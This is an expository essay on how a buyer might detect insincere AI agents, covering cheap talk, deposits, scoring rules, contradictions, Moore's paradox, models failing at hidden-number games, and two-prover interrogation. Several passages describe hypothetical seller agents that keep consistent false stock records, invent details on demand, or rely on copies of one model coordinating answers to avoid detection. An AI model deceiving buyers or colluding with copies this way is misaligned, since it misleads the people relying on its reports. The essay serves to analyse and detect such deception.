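The speaker knows a number $t$ between 0 and 1, such as the right level of spending on a project. The listener knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the speaker's message, the listener picks a number $y$ and wants it as close to $t$ as possible. The speaker wants it as close as possible to $t + b$, where $b$ is the speaker's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between $y$ and its ideal. Both know $b$, which we set at 0.1.

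The speaker can't credibly report $t$ exactly. If the listener believed its reports, the speaker would add 0.1 to each one. If the listener then subtracted 0.1, the speaker would add 0.2, and so on, because there is no penalty for exaggerating further.

A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the speaker says only whether $t$ is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at $c$. On hearing "low", the listener picks the middle of the lower range, $c/2$, and on hearing "high", the middle of the upper range, $(1+c)/2$. For the speaker to have no reason to cheat on either side of the line, it must be indifferent between the two messages when $t$ is exactly $c$. Its ideal at that point, $c + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the listener's two choices:

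$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the listener picks 0.15 or 0.65. If $t$ is 0.25, the speaker would like 0.35. It can get 0.15 by saying "low", which misses by 0.2, or 0.65 by saying "high", which misses by 0.3. So it truthfully says "low", because the only exaggeration available would move the listener too far. A line at 0.5 wouldn't work, because the listener would pick 0.25 or 0.75, and a speaker who knew that $t$ was 0.45 would wrongly say "high".

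Finer reports require a smaller bias. An equilibrium with $k$ different messages exists only if $b$ is below $1/(2k(k-1))$, which is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three. At a bias of 0.1, the speaker can therefore use at most two messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models built on the same theory, lists the splits for other biases, with up to seven messages at 0.01, four at 0.04 and three at 0.08. At 0.25 or more, the dividing line between two messages would have to be at zero or below, so the speaker can convey nothing.

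Even two messages help considerably. With no information, the listener would pick 0.5 every time, with an average squared error of about 0.083. With the split at 0.3, the error falls to 0.031. The speaker gains as much as the listener, so both prefer two messages to none.

None of this proves that biased speakers lie. In the two-message equilibrium, the speaker says "low" when the number is low and "high" when it is high. A student in the lecture suggested that the speaker would sometimes be lying, but the lecturer disagreed. The result limits how much a listener can learn, whatever words the speaker uses. As Sobel (2007) notes in *Signaling Games*, messages in this model get their meaning only from how the players use them. A speaker could say "0.9" whenever the number is above 0.3, and a listener who knew the custom would learn just as much, although most of those statements would be literally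 false.

### Changing what a lie costs

When interests conflict too much for cheap talk to work, the buyer can try to make lying expensive. This gives the buyer a reason to expect honesty if the seller has the goals the buyer assumes. It doesn't verify sincerity, because a seller with other goals might lie and accept the cost. For example, a rival's agent that wants the buyer's factory to stand idle may be willing to lose money on a false promise.

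A costly signal works if it is less of a burden for those who tell the truth. In the economist Michael Spence's classic model, which Sobel summarises, employers can observe workers' education but not their ability. Able workers find education easier, so they acquire more than less able workers would find worthwhile, which lets employers tell them apart. Warranties can work the same way. If a seller offers a $100 refund when its product fails, and a good product fails once in a hundred sales but a bad one every second time, the offer costs a good seller $1 per sale on average and a bad seller $50. If buyers' confidence is worth $20 per sale, only the good seller will make the offer. In general, being believed has to be worth more than the burden of sending the signal for an honest sender, but less for a dishonest one.

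But the warranty is itself a promise. If the seller can disappear without paying refunds, the offer costs a bad seller nothing and is cheap talk again. Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's model, all but the least able workers spend more on education than they would if employers could see their ability directly.

Preparations can signal intentions. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) describes a stag hunt in which players first equip themselves for stags or rabbits and then look at each other's gear from a distance. A player who sees a mismatch can make a noise that scares off all the animals, so both have to start again. Stag gear is better evidence than "I will cooperate" if it is useless for catching rabbits, but it is weaker evidence if a hunter can hide a rabbit net in the same bag.

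A seller can prove some facts, such as how much stock it has, by showing the buyer. A seller with a full warehouse will do so. One with slightly less will then do the same to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on down, until the buyer can assume that any seller who shows nothing has nothing. Sobel describes this result for cases where lying is impossible and every sender wants to look as good as it can. This disclosure reveals the seller's stock but not what the seller believed.

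Deposits work by threatening a loss. Suppose the seller leaves a sum $D$ with a third party and forfeits it if someone catches it lying, which happens with probability $q$. If a lie would gain the seller $G$, then the deposit deters a seller who cares only about its average profit when

$$qD > G$$

If a false stock report is worth $50 and an inspector catches one in five, the deposit has to exceed $250 to deter lying. If the inspector catches only one in a hundred, the deposit has to exceed $5,000, which many honest sellers couldn't afford. The buyer also has to estimate the seller's gain, which depends on business the buyer can't see.

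The inspector checks the stock, not the seller's beliefs, so an honest seller also loses its deposit if its clerk makes a careless mistake about the stock. If the seller states an intention to ship, the parties can make the deposit depend on the shipment, but the deposit then enforces a commitment, whatever the seller intended.

Scoring rules come closest to rewarding sincerity itself. They apply when an agent states a probability, such as a 70% chance that the goods will arrive by Friday, and the buyer later finds out what happened. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that reports probability $r$ receives $K(1-(1-r)^2)$ if the event occurs and $K(1-r^2)$ if it doesn't, where $K$ is the largest possible payment. If the agent actually believes the probability is $p$, it expects to receive

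$$K\left[1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2\right]$$

The report affects only the last term, so the agent earns the most on average by reporting exactly what it believes. If $K$ is $100 and the agent's belief is 70%, an honest report earns $79 on average and a claim of certainty earns $70. A mistaken agent also expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes, even though its mistakes will cost it money.

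The rule no longer ensures honest reports when the agent has something else to gain. If claiming certainty would also win a sale worth $50, the agent would come out ahead despite giving up $9, and $K$ would have to exceed about $556 to prevent it. A smaller incentive leads to a smaller exaggeration. If the seller gains 20 cents for every percentage point it adds to the buyer's estimate and $K$ is $100, it will overstate its probability by 10 points. A buyer who knows this can subtract them, at least when the seller's belief is below 90%. That correction failed with cheap talk because exaggerating further was free, but here each extra point costs the seller more than the last.

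Scoring rules also work poorly for promises, because the seller decides whether to ship. It can collect the rule's full payment by announcing no chance of a Friday shipment and then not shipping.

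## Theory: what follows when one agent contradicts itself

Deposits and scoring rules work only if someone can later compare the seller's statements with the facts. A buyer that has only the messages can still compare them with one another. Singh suggested that contradictions might expose an insincere agent. A seller that reports ten units and then none was insincere at least once if its beliefs are consistent and didn't change between the two reports, but the buyer has to assume more than these two conditions.

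### The inference and its premises

Suppose the buyer receives a message asserting p and then one asserting not-p. It can conclude that the seller's agent was insincere at least once if five premises hold:

1. The same agent sent both messages.
2. The second message denies exactly what the first one asserted.
3. Both messages arrived as the agent sent them.
4. The agent's belief about p didn't change between the two messages.
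5. The agent doesn't believe both p and not-p at the same time.

To see why, write $B_1$ for what the agent believed when it sent the first message and $B_2$ for what it believed when it sent the second. If it was sincere both times, the first three premises give

$$B_1\,p \quad\text{and}\quad B_2\,\neg p$$

Because its belief about p didn't change, $B_2\,p$ is also true. This means the agent believed both p and not-p when it sent the second message, which the last premise rules out. So it asserted at least one thing it didn't believe.

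The first three premises are enough to show that at least one statement is false, since p and not-p can't both be true. The buyer needs the other two to conclude that at least one was also insincere.

American law on false testimony distinguishes false statements from insincere ones. Under the U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, if a witness under oath knowingly makes two statements so inconsistent that one must be false, the indictment doesn't have to specify which. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the government doesn't have to prove which one was false either. But witnesses have a defence if they believed each statement when they made it.

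The statute doesn't require the two statements to be close together in time, as long as both fall within the limitation period. Singh requires them to be made "at about the same time", but this supports only the premise that the agent's belief didn't change. Two messages sent a second apart may still come from different agents, use a word in different senses or arrive garbled. An agent can also hold conflicting beliefs for years.

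Two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same time, whenever they are made. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) restates Aristotle's principle that the same attribute can't both belong and not belong to a thing at the same time and in the same respect. The seller that reports ten units at nine o'clock and none at noon may therefore be right both times. But if it says at noon, "I had no units at nine," it contradicts its earlier report as directly as if it had said so a second later. The delay only gives it more time to change its mind about nine o'clock, for instance because it finds a sale that nobody had recorded.

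How short the gap has to be depends on the agent. A person rarely learns anything new about a warehouse's stock mid-sentence, but a program can read a new database entry between two messages sent a millisecond apart. Intentions can change even faster than beliefs about stock, because they can change without new outside information. A seller may intend to ship on Friday and drop that intention a moment later because it has finished comparing two offers.

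Even if all five premises hold, the buyer can't tell which message was insincere. Both were insincere if the seller believes there are four units or has no idea how many there are. The buyer also doesn't learn why the seller was insincere. The seller may have wanted to keep the buyer interested, to hide its stock from a competitor it suspected was asking, or to test whether anyone was paying attention.

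### Innocent explanations

New information is the most ordinary reason for an agent to contradict itself. A seller reports ten units, then its program reads an order that another customer placed an hour ago, and it reports that there were none to sell after all. Buyers should want sellers to make such corrections. The false-testimony statute also allows for them: in some circumstances, witnesses who admit during the same proceeding that they said something false can't be prosecuted for it.

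The two statements may also use a term differently. One part of the seller's software may count every unit on the shelves as "in stock", while another leaves out units that customers have reserved. If all ten units on the shelves are reserved, "ten in stock" and "none in stock" are both true, each in its own sense. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1993) adopted a test that guards against this in false-testimony cases. The difference must go beyond "mere vagueness, uncertainty, or equivocality", and it must be impossible for both statements, taken in context, to be true.

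Sometimes the terms do mean the same thing but the speaker doesn't know it. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* retells Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who sees pictures of London while living in France and says "Londres est jolie". He later settles in a seedy part of London, learns English from the people around him, and says that London isn't beautiful, without realising that the two names refer to the same city. A seller's agent is in Pierre's position if its catalogue lists one product under two codes. It may report ten units under one code and none under the other, and only a buyer that knows the codes are equivalent will notice the contradiction.

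A shared account can make two speakers look like one. If a seller's sales agent and returns agent send messages from the same address, the messages may contradict each other even though each agent is sincerely reporting what its own records show. A digital signature doesn't fully solve this, because it shows only that the sender had the key, and the two agents may share a key.

Messages can also change on the way. A dropped "not" turns a denial into an assertion, and a voice system may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty". The buyer can reduce this risk by repeating the message back and asking for confirmation.

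It is harder to say which premise fails when the agent's output is partly random. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so they may answer the same question differently each time. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) drew repeated answers to factual questions from four models, varying the wording and the degree of randomness, and found their answers across languages "systematically unstable".

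Suppose a seller's agent answers "ten" 90% of the time and "none" the other 10%. A buyer that asks twice will get contradictory answers 18% of the time. If we take "ten" to be the agent's belief, then "none" is insincere by definition, even if it was a slip. If we say the agent has no settled belief, neither answer was sincere. If we say it believes whatever it has just generated, its belief changed and both answers were sincere. We can't tell from the program which description is right, as with Singh's agent Avi and its humidity sensor. Under all three descriptions, the agent wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

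Finally, an agent may really believe both p and not-p because it keeps its beliefs in separate parts. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that people's beliefs are often fragmented this way, so information that guides them in one situation is missing in another. One example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In Egan's telling, if someone had asked Lewis which way was north, he would have pointed at right angles to the street when he was on it, but along the tracks when he was on the train. Both answers would have been sincere, but they can't both be right if the street and the tracks are parallel, as he believed.

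Egan also describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked if the name was Gretl. She recognises the name but can't recall it unprompted. A listener who heard "I don't know" followed by "Yes, of course" might wrongly suspect that she had been hiding something.

In software, an agent's fragments can be literally separate parts, though critics object that talk of fragments only redescribes such behavior figuratively. A seller, for example, may have one database for each region and answer from whichever is closest to the buyer. Language models show something similar across languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages, built to study how models trained mainly on English often fail to express what they know in other languages. A buyer that asks the same model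 in English and in Bulgarian may get conflicting answers without either being a lie.

### Many statements that cannot all be true

Any two of Lewis's three beliefs could be true together, but not all three, so someone who compared his statements in pairs would have missed the conflict. With larger sets, a conflict can arise even if the speaker has thought carefully about everything it says.

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, gave the standard example. An author makes many assertions $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in a book and believes each of them. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains some, and admits as much in the preface. The preface therefore asserts

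$$\neg(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n)$$

which can't be true if every statement in the book is. Yet the author sincerely believes all of it and has good reason to.

A seller's agent might sincerely contradict itself by publishing a catalogue of 300 stock counts with a note that at least one of them is wrong. If each count has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The seller should be about 95% confident in the note and 99% confident in each count. A buyer that fed the catalogue and the note into a logic checker would find a contradiction, but leaving out the note would make the seller less candid.

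Makinson's own solution was to distinguish the rationality of each belief from that of the whole set. Each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set isn't, so an author who wants a rational set has to change something. Makinson called this implication "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes the more tolerant view of the philosopher Henry Kyburg. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose, although one of these beliefs must be false. Kyburg held that it is irrational to believe a single statement that can't be true, but that it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that must contain a falsehood.

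Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, denies that any rational beliefs in such cases are really inconsistent. On this account, an ordinary author's beliefs are fragmented, so they don't have to be consistent as a single system. An ideal author with perfect memory and unlimited powers of reasoning would have no reason to write the preface. The claim about the ideal author is hard to accept when the author is a program. It may remember all 300 counts perfectly and still know that about one in a hundred is wrong, because perfect memory doesn't make the people who counted the boxes more accurate. The dispute matters little to the buyer, since nobody in it accuses the author of insincerity.

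The number of conflicting statements does matter to the buyer. If a set of statements can't all be true, at least one is false whatever the facts are, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. Suppose an agent asserts something only if it considers it at least 95% likely. Each statement then adds at most 5%, so an agent whose probabilities are coherent and don't change can't sincerely make a conflicting set of fewer than 20 statements. With a threshold of 99%, the minimum rises to 100, as in Kyburg's lottery. A direct contradiction is the extreme case, because nobody with coherent probabilities can consider both p and not-p more than 50% likely. The buyer therefore has reason to take a conflict among a few statements more seriously than one spread across a whole catalogue.

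### Moore's sentence

A single statement can also raise the suspicion. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that there is something absurd about asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sentence may well be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. Moore's explanation for the absurdity was that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the first half of the sentence implies a belief that the second half denies.

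The sincerity condition gives the same result. To assert the sentence sincerely, an agent would have to believe all of it:

$$B(p \wedge \neg Bp)$$

An agent that sent this message sincerely would believe p and also believe that it doesn't believe p. Sadek and colleagues assumed that agents are never wrong about their own attitudes, so the agent would both believe p and not believe p, which is a contradiction. Under their rules, therefore, no agent can send this message sincerely. Because there is only one message, the buyer doesn't have to consider whether the agent's belief changed between messages, but it does have to assume that the agent knows its own beliefs.

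*Moore's paradox and the priority of belief thesis* (Williams, 2013) sets out a second version, "p, but I believe that not-p". An agent that knows its own mind could say this sincerely only if it believed both p and not-p. In either version, the buyer can't tell which half is insincere.

Sentences close to Moore's come up in ordinary business. A shop assistant may say, "We have it, but our system shows none." If a warehouse manager tells a seller's agent that ten units have arrived but aren't in the agent's records yet, the agent might pass this on as "There are ten, but I have no record of them". This is Moore's sentence only if we count nothing but the records as the agent's beliefs. *Sincerely Asserting What You Do Not Believe* (Pruss, 2012) describes a similar case: an expert tells someone "Q and you don't believe that Q", and the listener, a little slow to react, repeats it in the first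 person.

Pruss also questions whether sincerity requires belief. In one example, someone loses their hearing in an earthquake and wrongly concludes that they can't speak either. They try to tell a rescuer, in English, that they can speak Polish out loud. They believe this is false, but they know it will be true if the words come out. Pruss considers the assertion sincere. An agent would be in the same position if it thought its network connection was down and sent "My connection is working", because the message will be true if anyone receives it. The definition used so far counts this message as insincere, which is a strange result. Such cases are rare, and Pruss accepts that the usual principles hold in normal ones.

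Moore's sentence is absurd only if the speaker asserts it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 12 language models with a story about Robin, who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds, "but I don't believe that". With reasoning switched on, the models were on average 53 percentage points more likely to answer that Robin made sense when she read the sentence aloud than when she asserted it. For an ordinary sentence, the difference was 6 points. But the models' reasoning suggested that they were applying a learned rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin believed. A buyer that uses a language model to look for insincerity therefore can't take the model's success with this famous sentence as evidence that it will do well with less familiar ones.

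The inference from a contradiction also requires that the agent spoke for itself both times. A broker's agent may forward "ten units" from one supplier and "none" from another without vouching for either. A language model may say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it while playing Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but had little effect on its internal representation of what is true. To a listener who doesn't know about the role, the model's statements will look like an ordinary contradiction.

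### Consistent statements from an agent that believes none of them

If the buyer finds no contradiction, it can't conclude that the seller is sincere. Any consistent set of statements describes some possible situation. An agent with no opinion about the real situation can pick an imaginary one and answer every question as if it were real. Its statements will never conflict, even though it believes none of them. The two-record agent does this with a false stock record, but an agent can do it without keeping such a record.

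*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) gives an exact example from the game of Bulls-and-Cows. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess by the other player, the host says how many of the guessed digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a computer to check after every answer which ones still fit.

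Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that never chooses a secret number. At each guess it picks at random one of the numbers that fit all its earlier answers, responds as if that were the secret, and then discards it, so it never contradicts itself. An honest host that chooses its number at random produces the same games with the same probabilities. In 300 simulated games against each host, the guesser averaged 5.92 guesses against both. Comparing the answers therefore cannot reveal whether the host was sincere when it said that it had chosen a number.

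Another host in the simulation picks whichever answer leaves the most numbers still possible. Its answers are also consistent, but the guesser needed 8.37 guesses on average, 41% more than against an honest host. A seller could similarly wait until a buyer asks before deciding how many units to claim, then choose the figure that serves it best among those that fit its earlier statements.

The host in the game can prove that it didn't change its number. Before the first guess, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the number, from which nobody can feasibly work out the number itself. At the end it reveals the number, and the guesser checks that it matches the fingerprint. A seller could publish a fingerprint of its stock figure too, but this would prove only that it hadn't changed the figure since then. The figure could still have been false from the start, because it has to match the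 seller's actual stock, while the host was free to choose its number.

### What it costs to stay consistent

Contradictions can expose liars only if consistency is harder for liars than for honest speakers. Honest speakers have an advantage because the facts they report are already consistent. A seller who really has ten units can look up which shelf they are on, when they arrived and what they weigh. A liar who has prepared only the number has to invent these details when the buyer asks, make them fit, and remember them in case the buyer asks again. This gets harder as the buyer asks more questions the liar didn't foresee and as the liar has more earlier answers to remember.

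In Bulls-and-Cows, a host's earlier answers quickly limit what it can say later without contradicting itself. With an honest host, a median of 3,864 numbers remain possible after the first answer, 542 after the second, and only one by the fifth. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulation, a host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns and in 79% after five. Even a host that considered its earlier answers on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games.

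They also played five games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. In each game, it said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. The guesser tried that number, and ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, it named one that conflicted with five of its seven answers.

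The explanation is that a standard chat system gives the model the conversation so far at every turn, and often nothing else from earlier turns. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent limited in this way can't hold a fixed secret that the conversation leaves open. Suppose the visible letters in a game of Hangman are C, A and a blank, and the player guesses T. The host should say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that sees only the conversation will say yes with the same probability in both, and can't be keeping to one of the two words. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a guessing game in which the model is supposed to be thinking of an object. The model might agree that the object is heavier than an elephant,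 and later agree that it is lighter than a cat.

These contradictions show that the claim to have chosen a number or an object was false. They aren't evidence of a plan to deceive, and a more deceitful program could easily have avoided them by storing a number. Baldelli and colleagues restored consistency by giving models a private memory. Some newer systems keep a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which can serve the same purpose.

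What the program stores matters. ChatGPT had a log of everything it had said, because the system fed the conversation back to it, but at every turn it had to work out which numbers fitted all its earlier answers. With a stored number, each answer takes one simple comparison, and Kocakir and Ugurdag propose leaving that to ordinary code so that the model can't get it wrong. Memory isn't always enough, though. Baldelli and colleagues report that one of their models stayed consistent in only 16–20% of runs when it played a patient with a hidden illness, although memory had raised consistency in Hangman to as much as 100%.

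The two-record agent can maintain its false stock table with almost no effort, even if the table includes shelf numbers and delivery dates. If a buyer asks for a detail that isn't in the table, the agent can generate one that fits and save it for next time. A human liar has to remember earlier answers, but the agent can look them up, just as an honest agent would look up the facts. The deception works less well if the buyer can compare the table with records that the seller doesn't control.

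### How much a contradiction should change the buyer's mind

The buyer will rarely be certain that all five premises hold, so it has to weigh a contradiction as evidence. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the speaker is insincere than if it is sincere. Multiplying the odds of insincerity before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

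$$\text{odds after} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 sellers are insincere, and that 12% of the insincere sellers and 6% of the sincere ones contradict themselves while dealing with a buyer. Then 12 insincere sellers contradict themselves, and so do 54 sincere ones, for innocent reasons. A seller that contradicts itself therefore has a 12 in 66 chance of being insincere, or about 18%, up from 10%. Among the 934 sellers that don't contradict themselves, 88 are insincere, or about 9.4%. A contradiction is therefore a reason for the buyer to ask more questions, but the absence of one is almost no evidence of sincerity.

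The buyer may learn more by comparing the seller's statements with independent records, such as a warehouse's or a carrier's. Suppose these conflict with what the seller said in 50% of insincere cases and 5% of sincere ones. The likelihood ratio is then 10 instead of 2, and a conflict raises the probability of insincerity from 10% to about 53%. The table gives these results along with two variations:

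| Observation | If insincere | If sincere | Likelihood ratio | Probability of insincerity, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12% | 6% | 2 | 18% |
| No contradiction | 88% | 94% | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| Conflict with records | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| No conflict with records | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| Contradiction within one minute | 4% | 0.5% | 8 | 47% |
| Contradiction, where liars keep a log | 3% | 6% | 0.5 | 5.3% |

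The contradiction within one minute shows how Singh's phrase can help. All sellers contradict themselves less often within so short an interval, but if most innocent contradictions come from new information, the short interval removes a larger share of them than of the insincere ones. A contradiction is then much stronger evidence of insincerity, although the buyer will seldom see one.

In the last row, insincere sellers keep a careful log and contradict themselves less often than sincere ones, who correct their mistakes as they find them. A contradiction then makes it *less* likely that the seller is insincere. A buyer that doesn't know which kind of insincere seller it might face can't be sure whether a contradiction is evidence of sincerity or insincerity.

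A statement can also conflict with the records for innocent reasons, such as a clerk forgetting to record a sale. If half the sincere sellers kept such poor books that their statements conflicted with the records, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and the conflict would not be evidence for or against sincerity, though the buyer would still know that somebody's figures were wrong.

Repeated contradictions count as separate evidence of insincerity only if they have separate causes. Two independent contradictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability of insincerity from 10% to about 31%. But a seller whose two databases disagree may give the same pair of answers every time the buyer asks, and ten contradictions are then hardly more informative than one.

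## Theory: comparing statements across several agents

A seller that logs its answers can avoid contradicting itself. The buyer can remove this advantage by questioning two agents separately, so that neither sees the other's answers. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, worked out what such questioning can prove. They compare it to interrogating two suspects who have spent a long time preparing a joint alibi.

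In their model, two "provers" try to convince a "verifier" that a statement is true. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questions start, they can't exchange messages or see each other's questions. The verifier chooses its questions at random, so the provers can't know them in advance.

### Testing a claim with two agents

Graph colouring shows how this works. Suppose a delivery company claims that three vans are enough for tomorrow's deliveries. We can represent the deliveries as a graph, with a point for each delivery and a line, or edge, between any two that overlap and so need different vans. If each van has a colour, the company is claiming that the graph has a proper three-colouring, in which no edge has the same colour at both ends.

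Nimavat (2023), in *Graph Theory and Its Uses in Graph Algorithms and Beyond*, describes a test that a customer could run on two of the company's agents:

1. Pick an edge at random and ask the first agent for the colours of both ends. It has to name two different colours.
2. Pick one of those ends at random and ask the second agent for its colour.
3. Accept the answers if the two agents give that end the same colour.

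If a proper colouring exists, the agents can memorise it and pass every time. If none exists, every plan has a weak point. The second agent's plan gives each point a colour, so it amounts to a colouring of the whole graph, and at least one edge must have the same colour at both ends. For that edge, the first agent has to name two different colours, so it disagrees with the second agent about at least one end. In a graph with $m$ edges, the customer picks this edge with probability $1/m$, and then an end where the agents disagree with probability at least 1/2:

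$$P(\text{mismatch}) \ \geq\ \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2m}$$

Answering at random doesn't help the agents, because it only means choosing among fixed plans that each carry at least this risk.

Take four deliveries, A to D, that all happen at the same time. Each overlaps with the other three, so there are six edges, and three vans can't be enough. The second agent might plan to say that A is red, B green, C blue and D red, which is wrong only for the edge between A and D. For that edge, the first agent might say "A is red and D is green". The customer catches them by picking this edge and then D, which has a probability of 1/6 × 1/2, or 1 in 12. The agents can't do better than this, so their chance of surviving 50 rounds is at most

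$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{50} \approx 1.3\%$$

This figure assumes that the customer finishes each round before starting the next. The agents may confer between rounds without changing it, because the next question is random. If the customer sends all 50 questions at once, an agent can base each answer on all the questions it receives. This weakens the guarantee, but Nimavat cites a theorem that the chance of escaping detection still shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

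Small errors in large graphs take longer to find. If one of 1,097 edges is bad, each round has only a 1 in 2,194 chance of exposing the agents, and the customer needs about 9,500 rounds to reduce their chance of escaping detection to 1.3%. But if at least a tenth of the edges are wrong in every possible colouring, each round has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing them, however large the graph is.

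The customer could ask for the whole colouring and check it, but the company may not want to reveal its schedule. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two provers can convince a verifier of any statement that has an efficiently checkable proof, while revealing only that the statement is true. Earlier methods with a single prover relied on unproven cryptographic assumptions, which separating the provers makes unnecessary.

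Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues ran a colouring proof of this kind with real hardware in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020). Their provers split each point's colour, a number from 0 to 2, into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, wrapping around so that 0 follows 2. In some rounds, two verifiers asked for different halves of the same edge's colours and checked that its ends had different colours. In others, they asked both provers for the same half at a shared point and checked that the answers matched. The graph had 588 points and 1,097 edges, and half a million rounds took about a second.

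### What a mismatch proves, and when agents can avoid one

A mismatch proves that the agents aren't both answering from the same proper colouring. Such a colouring may still exist, because one of the agents may have an old copy of the schedule. The customer learns more when the agents pass, because after enough rounds without a mismatch, a proper colouring almost certainly exists.

Neither result depends on what the agents believe. Two agents that sincerely trust a faulty schedule will eventually fail the test, and two agents trying to deceive the customer with a schedule they believe is faulty will pass if it happens to be correct.

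The test works because the agents have no consistent false story to tell. If a graph can't be properly coloured, every colouring gives the same colour to at least two connected vertices. A false claim about warehouse stock, however, can be consistent, because an empty warehouse could have held ten units. Two agents can each carry a copy of the same false stock record, and their answers will match on everything in it. The buyer can then catch them only by asking questions that the record doesn't cover, which is also how interviewers try to catch pairs of human suspects.

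The buyer also has to stop the agents from conferring. Alikhani and colleagues did this by placing the provers so far apart that each round ended before a signal travelling at the speed of light could pass between them. In one experiment the provers were 60 metres apart, which light covers in 200 nanoseconds, and each round took at most 192 nanoseconds. In another they were 390 metres apart, which allowed 1.3 microseconds. This works for purpose-built electronics that only have to look up and combine a few numbers, but two agents that take a second to answer would have to be 300,000 kilometres apart. In an ordinary open system, the buyer cannot tell whether two programs are exchanging messages.

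In principle, provers can also coordinate without messages by sharing entangled quantum particles. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) analyses a game in which two players pretend that a ring with an odd number of points can be coloured with two colours so that neighbouring points differ. For a ring of three points, the paper's formulas give the best strategy without entanglement an 83% chance of passing a round, and the best strategy with entanglement 93%. Alikhani and colleagues don't know whether their protocol is secure against provers who share entanglement, though it appears to be.

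### Two copies of one model

Copies of one language model can agree without conferring in a simpler way, by thinking of the same answer. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When matching earned a reward, two independent copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When giving different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people.

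*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) also found that models often coordinate as well as people or better, and that models from the same family coordinate more than mixed groups. People were clearly better on one set of questions, partly because the obvious answer sometimes depended on culture. Giving a model more time to reason didn't improve its coordination.

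Matching answers are therefore weaker evidence when they come from two copies. Suppose two truthful agents agree on an unforeseen detail, such as a shelf number, 95% of the time. If two liars match 31% of the time, as the people in the experiment did, then agreement on five unrelated details is about 270 times as likely from truthful agents as from liars. If the liars match 72% of the time, as the copies did, it is only four times as likely. The actual rates depend on the question, and a buyer can make liars match less often by asking for details with no obvious answer, such as the weight of a box in grams.

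Honest copies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

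Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, both accept about 2.1%. If the more accurate model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, both accept 5%, the maximum, and comparing their answers never exposes an error by the more accurate model.

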